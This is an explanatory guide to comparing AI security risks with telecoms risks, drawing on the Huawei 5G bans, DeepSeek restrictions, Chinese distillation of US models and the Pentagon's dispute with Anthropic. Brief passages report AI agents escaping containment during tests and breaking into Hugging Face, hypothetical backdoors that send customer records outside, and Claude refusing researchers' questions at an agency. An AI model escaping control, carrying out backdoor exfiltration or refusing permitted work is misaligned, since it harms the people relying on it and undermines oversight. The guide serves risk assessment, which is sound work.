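# How to assess security risks from advanced AI against those from telecoms and other critical technologies

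## Why AI is compared with telecoms, and the terms needed

A security risk assessment sets out who could use or attack a technology to cause harm, which weaknesses would let them, how likely that is and how much damage would follow. Governments have assessed telecoms networks this way for well over a decade, and now have to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). Often an official with a single budget and a single set of legal powers must decide how much attention to give AI relative to phone and broadband networks.

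Governments have already taken similar legal measures against Chinese telecoms equipment and Chinese AI. In 2022 the British government directed 35 telecoms operators to remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, from their public 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). In late July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and other companies' products that use its technology, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into American companies that build on Chinese models. That inquiry ended in November with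 a call to ban such models from federal systems and high-risk infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Officials need a comparison to judge whether such measures are proportionate, and the long dispute over telecoms equipment is the obvious one.

### The parts of a telecoms network and of an AI system

A mobile network has two main parts. The radio access network consists of the antennas and base stations that exchange radio signals with phones and other devices. The core is the routers and switches behind them, which carry calls and data onward. *5G Security Guidance* (2025), written for network operators by the Australian government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, places the more sensitive functions in the core: deciding who may use the network, routing voice and data, and billing. Operators run the network and are responsible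 for its security. Suppliers such as Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson make the equipment and keep sending software updates after the sale.

Telecoms networks are part of a country's critical infrastructure, the systems, such as power and water, whose failure would seriously harm it. The fifth generation of mobile technology (5G) made them harder to protect. In *Securing 5G Networks*, a brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, Williams gives the example of a driverless car, whose anti-collision sensors need an instant and reliable connection. To provide this, 5G shortens the distance signals travel by moving some functions of the core out into the radio access network, which includes the base stations. Operators used to guard the core closely and worry less about the base stations. They can no longer rely on that division, and much of the later dispute over Huawei was about how far it had broken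 down.

The central part of an AI system is its weights, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) defines as "the learned parameters determining how models process information". The weights are a very large file of numbers that does nothing until someone loads it onto computers, usually ones with specialised chips in a data centre. Many systems also have tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. An AI agent is a model that takes actions through such tools over many steps. The provider is the company that offers the model to users. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time.

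Who holds a model's weights, its trained parameters, matters a good deal for security. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over a network. The provider is therefore both supplier and operator, and can see what users send. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A company that downloads one becomes its operator, and the developer can no longer monitor or control that copy. One concern stated in the American notice on DeepSeek is that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities could gain access to sensitive US data. That concern applies to the hosted service, but not to a firm that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines in the US. The firm's copy still has whatever behaviour the developer trained into the model.

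That behaviour could include a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour planted in a product and triggered by a particular input or command. In telecoms, the typical fear is a secret way into a core router or base station that would let an outsider copy traffic or shut the equipment down. Williams points out that a supplier can add a backdoor through an update after the equipment has passed its security test. A downloaded model does not update itself, so a backdoor cannot be added to it this way, but a hosted model can change at any time without the user noticing.

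Chinese AI models and Huawei's equipment also have similar commercial advantages. Williams attributes Huawei's position partly to low prices and to its ability to supply devices, networks and data centres together. In a letter to the delivery company DoorDash, carried by EIN Presswire, the two House chairmen behind the 2026 inquiry concede that Chinese open-weight models offer competitive capability at lower cost, and an alternative to a small number of proprietary providers. Excluding either means losing these advantages, and an assessment that leaves out that loss will favour exclusion too easily.

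### Threat, vulnerability, impact and likelihood

Suppose a mobile operator serves 40,000 customers in a town and lets its equipment supplier install software updates from abroad. The threat is who or what could cause harm, in this case a foreign intelligence service that can give the supplier orders. The vulnerability is the weakness that makes the harm possible, in this case that the operator does not check the updates. The impact is how much harm follows. If a bad update shuts down the base stations for eight hours, 40,000 people lose service and some cannot call an ambulance. Likelihood is the chance that a stated event happens within a stated period, such as a 2 per cent chance of such a shutdown in any one year.

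An operator can change some of these but not others. Testing each update in a laboratory first reduces the vulnerability, and therefore the likelihood, but the intelligence service remains as hostile as before. An operator that switches suppliers may escape that particular threat but keep the vulnerability, because it also installs the new supplier's updates unchecked.

Likelihoods are comparable only when they cover the same period. If the chance of a shutdown is 2 per cent each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Comparing a ten-year forecast for AI with a one-year figure for telecoms would therefore make the AI risk look about nine times larger, even if both had the same 2 per cent annual chance.

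Impact also comes in several kinds. The Australian guidance distinguishes the availability of a network (whether it works), its integrity (whether anyone has tampered with it) and the confidentiality of what passes through it. The shutdown in the example is a loss of availability and an acute risk, a sudden event that needs an emergency response. The same supplier could instead copy customers' call records for years, which would be a chronic risk, a lasting condition that gradually wears down security. The copying would be harder to notice because, as Williams observes, a base station could appear to work normally while someone copies data from it.

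Planners usually cannot prepare for every version of an event, so they plan for a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For the operator, this might be a bad update that reaches all of its base stations at once and takes three days to reverse. A year-long simultaneous failure of every network in the country would be worse, but few planners would think it plausible enough to base a budget on.

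### Documented harm, demonstrated capability and projected harm

People who think AI gets too much attention often say telecoms risk is real and AI risk is speculative. To test this claim, we need to separate three kinds of evidence. Documented harm has occurred and been recorded. A demonstrated capability is something a system has done in a test, but with no record of it causing real harm. Projected harm is inferred from trends, theory or expert judgement, and has not yet been seen in the world or in a test.

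Harm involving telecoms is well documented. The Australian guidance refers to significant data leaks after opportunistic attacks on infrastructure operators, including telecoms companies. Williams recalls that in 2016 hackers hijacked cheap chips in security cameras and video recorders and used them to take down multiple internet domains. *A Concise Guide to Huawei’s Cybersecurity Risks and the Global Responses*, from WITA, a trade-policy association in Washington, describes Huawei employees who actively helped customer governments with intelligence work, and the use of the company's networks to track the targets. The guide adds that flaws in Huawei's products played no part in those breaches, so the case provides evidence about the conduct of a supplier's staff but little evidence about the quality of its equipment.

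Evidence on the equipment mostly comes from inspection, so it falls under demonstrated capability. In March 2019 the British centre that audits Huawei's products reported persistent defects in how the company developed software, which it said brought "significantly increased risk to UK operators". The security firm Finite State analysed Huawei's products the same year and found flaws in hundreds of them, according to WITA's guide. Finding a flaw shows that an attacker could get in, but not that anyone has. Any attacker, not only the Chinese state, could exploit flaws left by sloppy engineering.

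The fear behind the 5G decisions was that a foreign government would one day order a supplier to spy through another country's network or switch it off. Williams bases this fear on Chinese companies' legal and political duty to assist in intelligence work if the state requests it, and on China's record of state-sponsored cybertheft. These are reasonable grounds for worry, but the projected harm is still an inference about what a government might do.

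AI also has entries in all three classes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations, according to *Sovereign Agents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of CNAS, a Washington think tank. OpenAI's own incident report of August 2026 attributes to its agents an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Because an outside company was broken into, this counts as documented harm and not only demonstrated capability, even though it arose from a test.

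Two other findings are actual demonstrations. In May 2026 Anthropic showed members of Congress how its model Mythos finds software vulnerabilities, an ability that helps both defenders and attackers. *Red Lines*, a CNAS report of June 2026, cites a finding that agents running on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on American models. Without the underlying rates, readers cannot tell whether the difference is between 1 and 12 per cent or between 8 and 96 per cent, which would call for different responses.

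*The US Must Win the AI Race*, from the House Select Committee on China, gives an example of projected harm. It quotes a letter in which the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, warns that AI could give non-state groups step-by-step instructions for building biological weapons. Moolenaar says such risks are "no longer hypothetical", but he also uses the words "may soon" and "could". An assessor should classify the claim by the evidence for it rather than by how firmly he states it.

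Telecoms and AI each have both documented and projected risks, so the contrast between real telecoms risk and speculative AI risk is a poor place to start. It tends to compare the documented risks of telecoms with the projected risks of AI. Telecoms does have a much longer record of harm, and an assessor who sorts the evidence may well conclude that it deserves more money this year. But evidence for one telecoms risk does not automatically support another. For example, a criminal's theft of a phone company's customer database is almost no evidence about whether a foreign state will sabotage base stations.

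### How telecoms became the yardstick

In October 2012 the Intelligence Committee of the US House of Representatives published the results of an investigation into Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker. It advised the government and its contractors to keep both companies' equipment out of their systems and encouraged private network operators to find other suppliers. The committee complained that the companies had not answered its questions fully, and concluded that it could not trust them to be free of foreign state influence. Its public case rested largely on who could give the suppliers orders. Also in 2012, Australia barred Huawei from bidding for contracts on its national broadband network (Council on Foreign Relations, *Cyber Week in Review*, 2018).

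Australia acted first on 5G. In August 2018 its ministers said in a statement, published by communications minister Mitch Fifield (2018), that involving vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" might leave a carrier unable to protect its network. The statement named no company. The 2025 guidance keeps this position. It explains that as sensitive functions move towards the edge of the network, an intruder there may bypass the old protections, and that the government has found no combination of technical controls that completely removes the risk.

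The United States restricted the use of Huawei equipment by federal agencies and contractors in 2018. On 15 May 2019 President Trump signed an executive order that prepared for a ban on the equipment in American networks generally, and the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 affiliates on its list of companies subject to export restrictions. Williams considered the export restrictions more consequential than the order because they cut into Huawei's supply of American components.

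The European Union left governments more choice. On 29 January 2020, after its member states had jointly assessed the risks, the European Commission endorsed a set of common measures, which its *Secure 5G networks* (2020) calls a toolbox. EUbusiness reported that member states agreed to assess each supplier's risk profile and restrict high-risk suppliers, excluding them where necessary from critical assets such as the network core, but that each government would decide on specific measures. A high-risk supplier here is one judged open to pressure or interference by a foreign state, whatever the technical quality of its products.

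In January 2020 the British government allowed Huawei a capped role outside the core of 5G networks. In July it reversed that decision, banning purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordering the removal of all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027, according to the UK Government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*. Johnston (2020), in *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*, put the cost at up to £2 billion and the delay at up to three years. The stated reason was a further round of American sanctions on 15 May 2020. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical adviser, had suggested that these sanctions made the risk of Huawei's continued presence too great. The announcement rested on this change in Huawei's circumstances rather than on a newly discovered backdoor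 or a recorded attack.

Huawei's security staff, writing for NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, objected to excluding companies because of where they are headquartered and argued that the risk could be mitigated. *5G and National Security*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, argued that such screening would in effect assess foreign governments and their hold over vendors rather than the vendors themselves. Williams supported keeping Huawei out of American critical infrastructure but noted that Iranian, North Korean and Russian hackers had already broken into US networks that did not use Chinese equipment.

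The telecoms standard therefore measures the exposure that comes from depending on a supplier that a foreign state can direct. It applies fairly directly to a Chinese open-weight model in an American company's software, but much less well to an AI agent that breaks into an outside company during a domestic test, since no foreign state need be involved.

The assessor therefore first decides which AI risk to compare with which telecoms risk, then collects the evidence on each side and grades it by class. The assessor next examines the properties that make each technology hard to secure, ranks the risks on official scales, and uses scenario models to make estimates where the data allow. The assessor can then weigh possible future harm against documented harm. Finally, the assessor chooses a response, checks the assessment for errors, and identifies the questions the comparison leaves open.

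## Decide which AI risk is being compared with which telecoms risk

Whether AI is a greater security risk than telecoms is several questions in one, because an AI system can pose a risk in five ways. It can come from an untrusted supplier, be stolen or sabotaged, or be used by an attacker. It can also act outside its authorisation with no attacker involved, or fail and harm the people who depend on it. Each risk calls for different evidence and usually a different remedy. The table pairs each one with the most similar telecoms risk.

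| Role of the AI system | Example | Telecoms counterpart | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product from an untrusted supplier | A US firm builds a Chinese open-weight model into its software | An operator installs Huawei equipment in its 5G network | A downloaded model receives no updates, so its developer has less continuing access than an equipment maker |
| Asset that someone steals or sabotages | A rival copies a US company's model | An intruder copies call records or cuts a cable | A copied model gives the thief a working capability; call records give only information |
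| Tool in an attacker's hands | An attacker uses a model to find software flaws | Hackers hijack connected cameras and use them to take down websites | A network carries an attack; a model can also supply skill that the attacker lacks |
| System that acts outside its authorisation | An agent breaks into an outside company during a test | None close; the nearest is a faulty update that spreads through a network | A faulty update does not choose a target or change its method |
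| Service on which others depend | A contractor's product stops working when its model provider withdraws | Customers cannot call an ambulance when base stations fail | A customer can often change models faster than an operator can replace a network |

Unauthorised action by the system itself has no close equivalent in telecoms. A bad update can shut down every base station in a region, but the equipment is not pursuing a task and does not look for another way in when something blocks it. An AI agent can be both the threat and the vulnerability. No spy or criminal is known to have directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The assessor should leave the telecoms column almost blank for this risk rather than fill it with concerns about Huawei.

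One company can also appear in more than one row. The order that removed DeepSeek's products from US federal systems treats it as an untrusted supplier, and American agencies separately accuse it of copying US models. Removing its products from government computers does nothing to stop such copying, so the assessor needs a separate entry for each role.

### How mixing the roles spoils a comparison

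Suppose a ministry compares a backdoor in Huawei's base stations with loss of control of an AI agent. Its staff guess that the chance of someone using the backdoor is 2 per cent a year and that the chance of an agent breaking into an outside network is 10 per cent. They report that AI is five times as risky as telecoms.

Even if both guesses are right, the minister can learn very little from their ratio. The Huawei event happens only if a foreign government decides to give an order, whereas the agent event can happen without a hostile party. Evidence about the first comes from Chinese law, the conduct of the Chinese state and inspection of Huawei's code, while evidence about the second comes from tests and incident reports. Buying from Ericsson instead of Huawei would remove most of the first risk, but buying an American agent instead of a Chinese one might not reduce the second at all, since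 the escapes disclosed in 2026 involved American companies' agents.

The same confusion can make AI look safer than it is. An assessor who applies the Huawei test to an AI agent asks only whether a foreign state can direct the agent's supplier. If none can, the assessor approves the agent, even though it may be unsafe for other reasons.

A better match for the Huawei backdoor is a backdoor in a Chinese model that handles the same operator's customer data. Both claims involve a foreign state, a supplier it can direct and a hidden function. The assessor wants to find the differences that remain, such as who installs updates and where the model runs.

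Sometimes a budget decision requires comparing risks across roles anyway. A treasury dividing one sum between telecoms security and AI security has to weigh backdoors against runaway agents. It can do this if the expected harm from each is stated in the same unit over the same period. It cannot assume that a remedy for one will work on the other, or that good evidence for one makes the other more believable.

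### A template for a comparable claim

A claim is ready for comparison when it includes an actor, a mechanism, a target, a harm, a period and the decision it informs. The table lists these for the mobile operator with 40,000 customers and for an AI system the same operator might buy.

| Part | Telecoms claim | AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A foreign intelligence service that can give the equipment supplier orders | A foreign intelligence service that can give the model's developer orders |
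| Mechanism | The supplier sends an update, which the operator installs unchecked, that switches off base stations | A phrase in a customer's message triggers trained-in behaviour, and the model sends account records to an outside address |
| Target | Base stations serving 40,000 customers | A customer-service agent with access to 40,000 accounts |
| Harm | Eight hours without service | Exposure of 40,000 people's records |
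| Period | The next 12 months | The next 12 months |
| Decision | Whether to renew the supplier's contract | Whether to build on this model or another |

The harms still differ, because one is a loss of availability and the other a loss of confidentiality. But an engineer can now test each claim by finding out whether the operator installs updates unchecked and whether the customer-service agent can send data outside the company. If the agent cannot send data out, the AI claim is false as written, whatever the foreign service intends.

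Public claims most often leave out the mechanism. "China could exploit our AI systems" has an actor and a vague target but no method of attack, so no engineer could test it. The decision being made determines how much detail the other parts need. An operator choosing between two models needs to know how their suppliers differ, while a regulator writing rules for all agents may not need to know who made them.

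### Copying American models: AI as an asset

In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory about an AI asset under attack, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies call distillation a legitimate technique in general, but they say six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, have used it since at least late 2024 to copy restricted capabilities of American models, in breach of the providers' terms of use.

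According to the agencies, the companies reached the models through proxy services known as "transfer stations", which evade geographic restrictions, and through resellers that hide users' identities. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. The companies extracted billions of tokens this way, tokens being the fragments of text that models read and write. They used some requests to try to get the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their answers.

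The advisory fits the template easily. The actors are six named companies, the mechanism is disguised use of a paid service, and the target is the abilities of American models. The harm is that the copiers develop competing models faster and more cheaply, which the agencies describe as a threat to American technological leadership. The advisory mainly informs decisions by US AI companies. The agencies urge them to look for suspicious patterns of use, subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers, and share intelligence.

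Telecoms offers only a loose parallel to this copying of AI models. A thief who wants call records has to get into the operator's systems, whereas the copiers used the models much as customers do. Making calls through a base station doesn't show anyone how to build one. The copying also harms the developer's commercial lead, without depriving the public of a service. The advisory is therefore poor evidence about whether a Chinese model inside an American company would spy on it. It is relevant to price, one of the attractions of Chinese models. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

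As written, the dates in the agencies' account do not fit. They say that DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and R1 came out early that year. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3. They also say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying, not that it ordered it.

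### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. People associate that label with foreign firms such as Huawei, and Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes this as the first such designation of an American company.

The dispute began over contract terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to accept. If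 it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps deem Claude essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products.

Hegseth's formal letters, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 applies to national security systems and concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The second is Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this section refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product, introduce unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. Both statutes also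 cover telecoms, so the same legal test could apply to a router and a language model.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data, or contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also argued that by insisting on its restrictions Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto". A government lawyer later told the California court that the worry was that Anthropic "will manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

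Anthropic replied that after delivering a model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, it would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud contractors would test before use. The government did not rebut this evidence and backed away from the backdoor claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery, and that the company's public hostility made it untrustworthy. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own contractors, but objected to the use of a law "designed to thwart intentional sabotage" in a dispute about contract terms.

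The government's case does not depend on the developer having remote access. A model's behaviour comes from its training, which the developer controls, and a refusal during combat could cost lives. Writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a system the military relies on.

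### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two labels in different courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the section 3252 label and the orders Trump and Hegseth had issued on social media. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the section 4713 label. The judges compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of courts managing how the military buys AI during a war. They did not decide whether the label was lawful, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

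Lin's final ruling of 27 August struck down the section 3252 label. She held that the statute is directed at covert acts, not at a supplier's open insistence on contract terms, and that the government had shown no basis for expecting sabotage. The Pentagon had also not given the required explanation of why milder measures would fail, and its risk assessment had not come from the under secretary for intelligence, although its own regulations require that. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Any assessor can use her method of comparing what the officials claimed with how they behaved. Days before calling the company a danger, Hegseth had threatened to declare it essential to national security. Michael had emailed Anthropic on 4 March to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

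On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 label by two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no hostile motive, but held that section 4713 does not require one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read section 4713 as requiring malicious intent too.

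Steptoe reports that the majority relied on two incidents: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The district court had played down what appear to be the same events. In its account, the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. It described the objection to the operation as a question from an unnamed executive, and said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed that the company had no objection. The incidents show that Claude can refuse official work, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic would deliberately make it do so.

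On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the section 3252 label is void and the section 4713 label is in force. Contractors must remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon work when a contracting officer tells them to.

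### What the case shows about naming a mechanism

Michael's memorandum put several of the five roles under one label. It covered a supplier switching off its product in wartime, which is the classic fear about Huawei; a model drifting, which is closer to a system acting outside its authorisation; and a supplier refusing certain work, which is a problem of dependence. Once the litigation separated these claims, engineers could check the one about switching off the product, and the government stopped relying on it.

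The mechanism also has to explain why the assessor is singling out one supplier. At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These concerns are fair, but they apply equally to Claude's competitors, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. Australia's 2018 statement on 5G did better by naming a feature that only some vendors had, which was exposure to a foreign government's extrajudicial directions.

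Anthropic stood out because it openly refused to support two uses. That could matter because a company that strongly objects to a task may well train a model that performs it badly or not at all. The obvious check is to test the model on the task before relying on it, and Lin noted that the Pentagon's record did not explain why such testing would be inadequate. The government's best reply is that no test can rule out a hidden trigger that nobody thought to try, but that reply concerns deliberate sabotage, the claim with the least evidence.

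The scope of a restriction can also show whether officials believe their own account of how the harm would occur. Wiley reports that, according to the government's lawyers, the section 3252 label would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. If Anthropic were likely to poison its models, code written by Claude would be an obvious way to compromise that system. The restriction is therefore more consistent with a dispute over terms of use than with a fear of sabotage.

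The documented harm came from the government's own orders. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model to keep serving a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. In March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, while British operators had more than seven years to remove Huawei from their 5G networks. Deadlines depend on politics as well as engineering, but the difference suggests that officials expect a model to be much easier to replace than a network.

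### The answer depends on who is asking

Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which is good at finding software flaws, shows how much a model's role depends on who is assessing the risk. The US National Security Agency began deploying Mythos in the spring of 2026, according to news reports cited by the district court, while the Pentagon was still calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In a September article, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a serious risk to Chinese critical infrastructure. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that the article appeared in the journal of China's internet regulator and said that AI was making it easier to find vulnerabilities and develop malware.

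Chen was describing a tool that an attacker would use. In the passage that Stan translates, he identifies a target and a mechanism but no attacker or period, and he gives no example of an attack. By the standard used here, his claim combines a demonstrated capability with a projected harm, as many American claims about Chinese technology do.

The telecoms risk also depends on who is assessing it. An American official sees Huawei's history as that of a supplier Beijing could direct, while a Chinese official can take the 2019 export restrictions as a warning about relying on American components. Both are claims about depending on a foreign supplier, and both can be true. An assessment should state whose security it measures, because two governments that apply the same method correctly may still rank the same AI model differently.

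### What research on the nuclear analogy adds

Researchers have argued for years about comparing AI with other technologies, mostly with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. For such reasons, scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole.

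Hatz accepts these differences but argues that they rule out only copying a nuclear policy directly. Other uses of the analogy need much less similarity. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people say precisely how AI differs, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and offers warnings. For example, one work in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1940s American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The lesson for AI is that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

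Hatz's review included only works that engaged closely with nuclear history and based recommendations on it, so the sample favours people who already found the analogy useful. The review shows what they use the analogy for, but not whether their recommendations were good.

Telecoms is a closer match for AI than nuclear weapons are, which makes the comparison with telecoms easier to misuse. A Chinese model and a Huawei router come from the same country, under the same laws, at similarly attractive prices, so an assessor can easily carry over more from one to the other than the evidence allows. The differences are often the most useful result of the comparison. For example, a British operator that takes down a Huawei base station knows the equipment is gone, but after a government bans an open-weight model, every copy already downloaded still works.

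## Collect the telecoms evidence

Most of the telecoms evidence an assessor needs is already public. European governments assessed 5G together in 2019, British inspectors spent years reading Huawei's code, and agencies and companies have since described several large intrusions. The assessment and the inspections dealt mainly with what might go wrong, so an assessor can compare them with the intrusions to check whether governments worried about the right things.

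### How EU governments assessed 5G

In March 2019 the European Commission asked every member state to assess the risks to its own 5G infrastructure. The governments submitted their results in July, relying largely on a common questionnaire. They answered from the state's point of view rather than the operators', and drew on telecoms regulators, cybersecurity authorities and intelligence services. The EU (2019) published the combined findings on 9 October as a coordinated risk assessment. The assessment follows ISO/IEC 27005, an international standard for information-security risk, and examines threats, assets and vulnerabilities before combining them into scenarios.

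Governments first compared the threats from accidents, individual hackers, politically motivated hackers, organised criminals, insiders and states. They gave each threat separate scores from 0 (lowest risk) to 5 (highest) for loss of confidentiality, availability and integrity, and the EU averaged the scores across countries. States and state-backed groups scored highest on all three. Insiders at an operator or subcontractor came next for confidentiality and availability, as did organised criminals for confidentiality.

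The highest average was 5, the top of the scale, and none was below 2. An average of 5 means that every government gave the top mark, unless the EU rounded the figure. That is strong agreement, but the governments were judging a mixture of motive and resources, not a probability. A score of 4 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 2. An assessor can use the scores to rank telecoms attackers against each other, but cannot compare them with AI scores from a different panel by subtracting one from the other.

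The governments then rated each part of the network by the kind and scale of harm an attacker could do there. A large majority rated the core as critical, along with the software that manages and coordinates the network's virtual functions. This software controls the equipment that carries calls, so an intruder who reaches it can spy or sabotage. The radio access network, including the base stations, was rated high. The links between base stations and the core, the exchanges between networks, and support systems such as billing were rated moderate to high.

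Many of the vulnerabilities on the EU's list have nothing to do with who made the equipment. Operators may have too few trained staff, install security fixes late, or manage remote access carelessly. But the list also includes the risk profile of each supplier, and one of the key parts of that profile is the likelihood that a non-EU government will interfere with the company. The EU gave four signs of this:

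- a strong link between the supplier and the government
- laws without democratic checks, or no security or data-protection agreement with the EU
- the supplier's ownership
- the government's ability to apply pressure, including through the place of manufacture

A supplier's legal environment therefore counts as a weakness in the network even if its code has no faults. The profile also covers the supplier's ability to keep delivering and the quality of its products and security practices. The EU added in a footnote that a capable state would look for flaws in any supplier's products, even if it had no influence over that supplier.

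### The nine scenarios and the ten that followed

The governments combined these parts into nine scenarios.

| Source of the risk | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Weak security measures | 1. A state attacker gets into a badly configured network and compromises its core or edge computers |
| | 2. A subcontractor with administrator rights misuses them, through rogue staff or because a foreign law requires it |
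| Supply chain | 3. State-backed spies use malware against poor-quality components in the core |
| | 4. An operator depends on one supplier, which can no longer deliver equipment or updates, for example because of sanctions |
| Attackers' usual methods | 5. A hostile state presses a supplier under its jurisdiction to provide access to sensitive parts of the network |
| | 6. Criminals take control of part of the network to extort money or defraud its users |
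| Dependence between systems | 7. Hackers take over the part of the network reserved for the emergency services |
| | 8. A large power failure brings networks down |
| Users' devices | 9. Attackers hijack household devices and sensors and use them to overwhelm the network |

Public argument about 5G mostly concerned scenario 5. A foreign state's legal power over a company is also one possible cause of scenario 2, but the other seven can happen without it. Britain's stated reason for its ban in July 2020 was close to scenario 4.

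The EU chose scenarios that mattered across the Union, would do serious damage and were new or becoming more likely with 5G. It did not rank them or give probabilities. Operators had barely begun to deploy 5G, so governments had to make assumptions about how people would use it.

By 2024 the EU had a broader assessment, covering fixed and satellite networks, submarine cables and internet routing as well as mobile networks. Scheidt (2024), in *EU policy on the cybersecurity of 5G networks*, presented it for the Commission at a forum held by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It has ten scenarios, this time with risk levels, and seven of them are high:

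- a wiper attack, which destroys data, causing a large outage
- a supply-chain attack that gives access to operators' systems
- an intrusion that prepares for later attacks
- interference by a foreign state with a supplier, a managed service provider or a submarine cable
- a flood of traffic that causes a large outage
- coordinated physical sabotage
- abuse of SS7, an old signalling system that phone networks use to exchange information, to intercept communications and locate people

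The ratings were high to moderate for fraudulent text messages that give attackers a way into other sectors, moderate for a regional outage after a power cut, and low for a large outage caused through the connections between networks.

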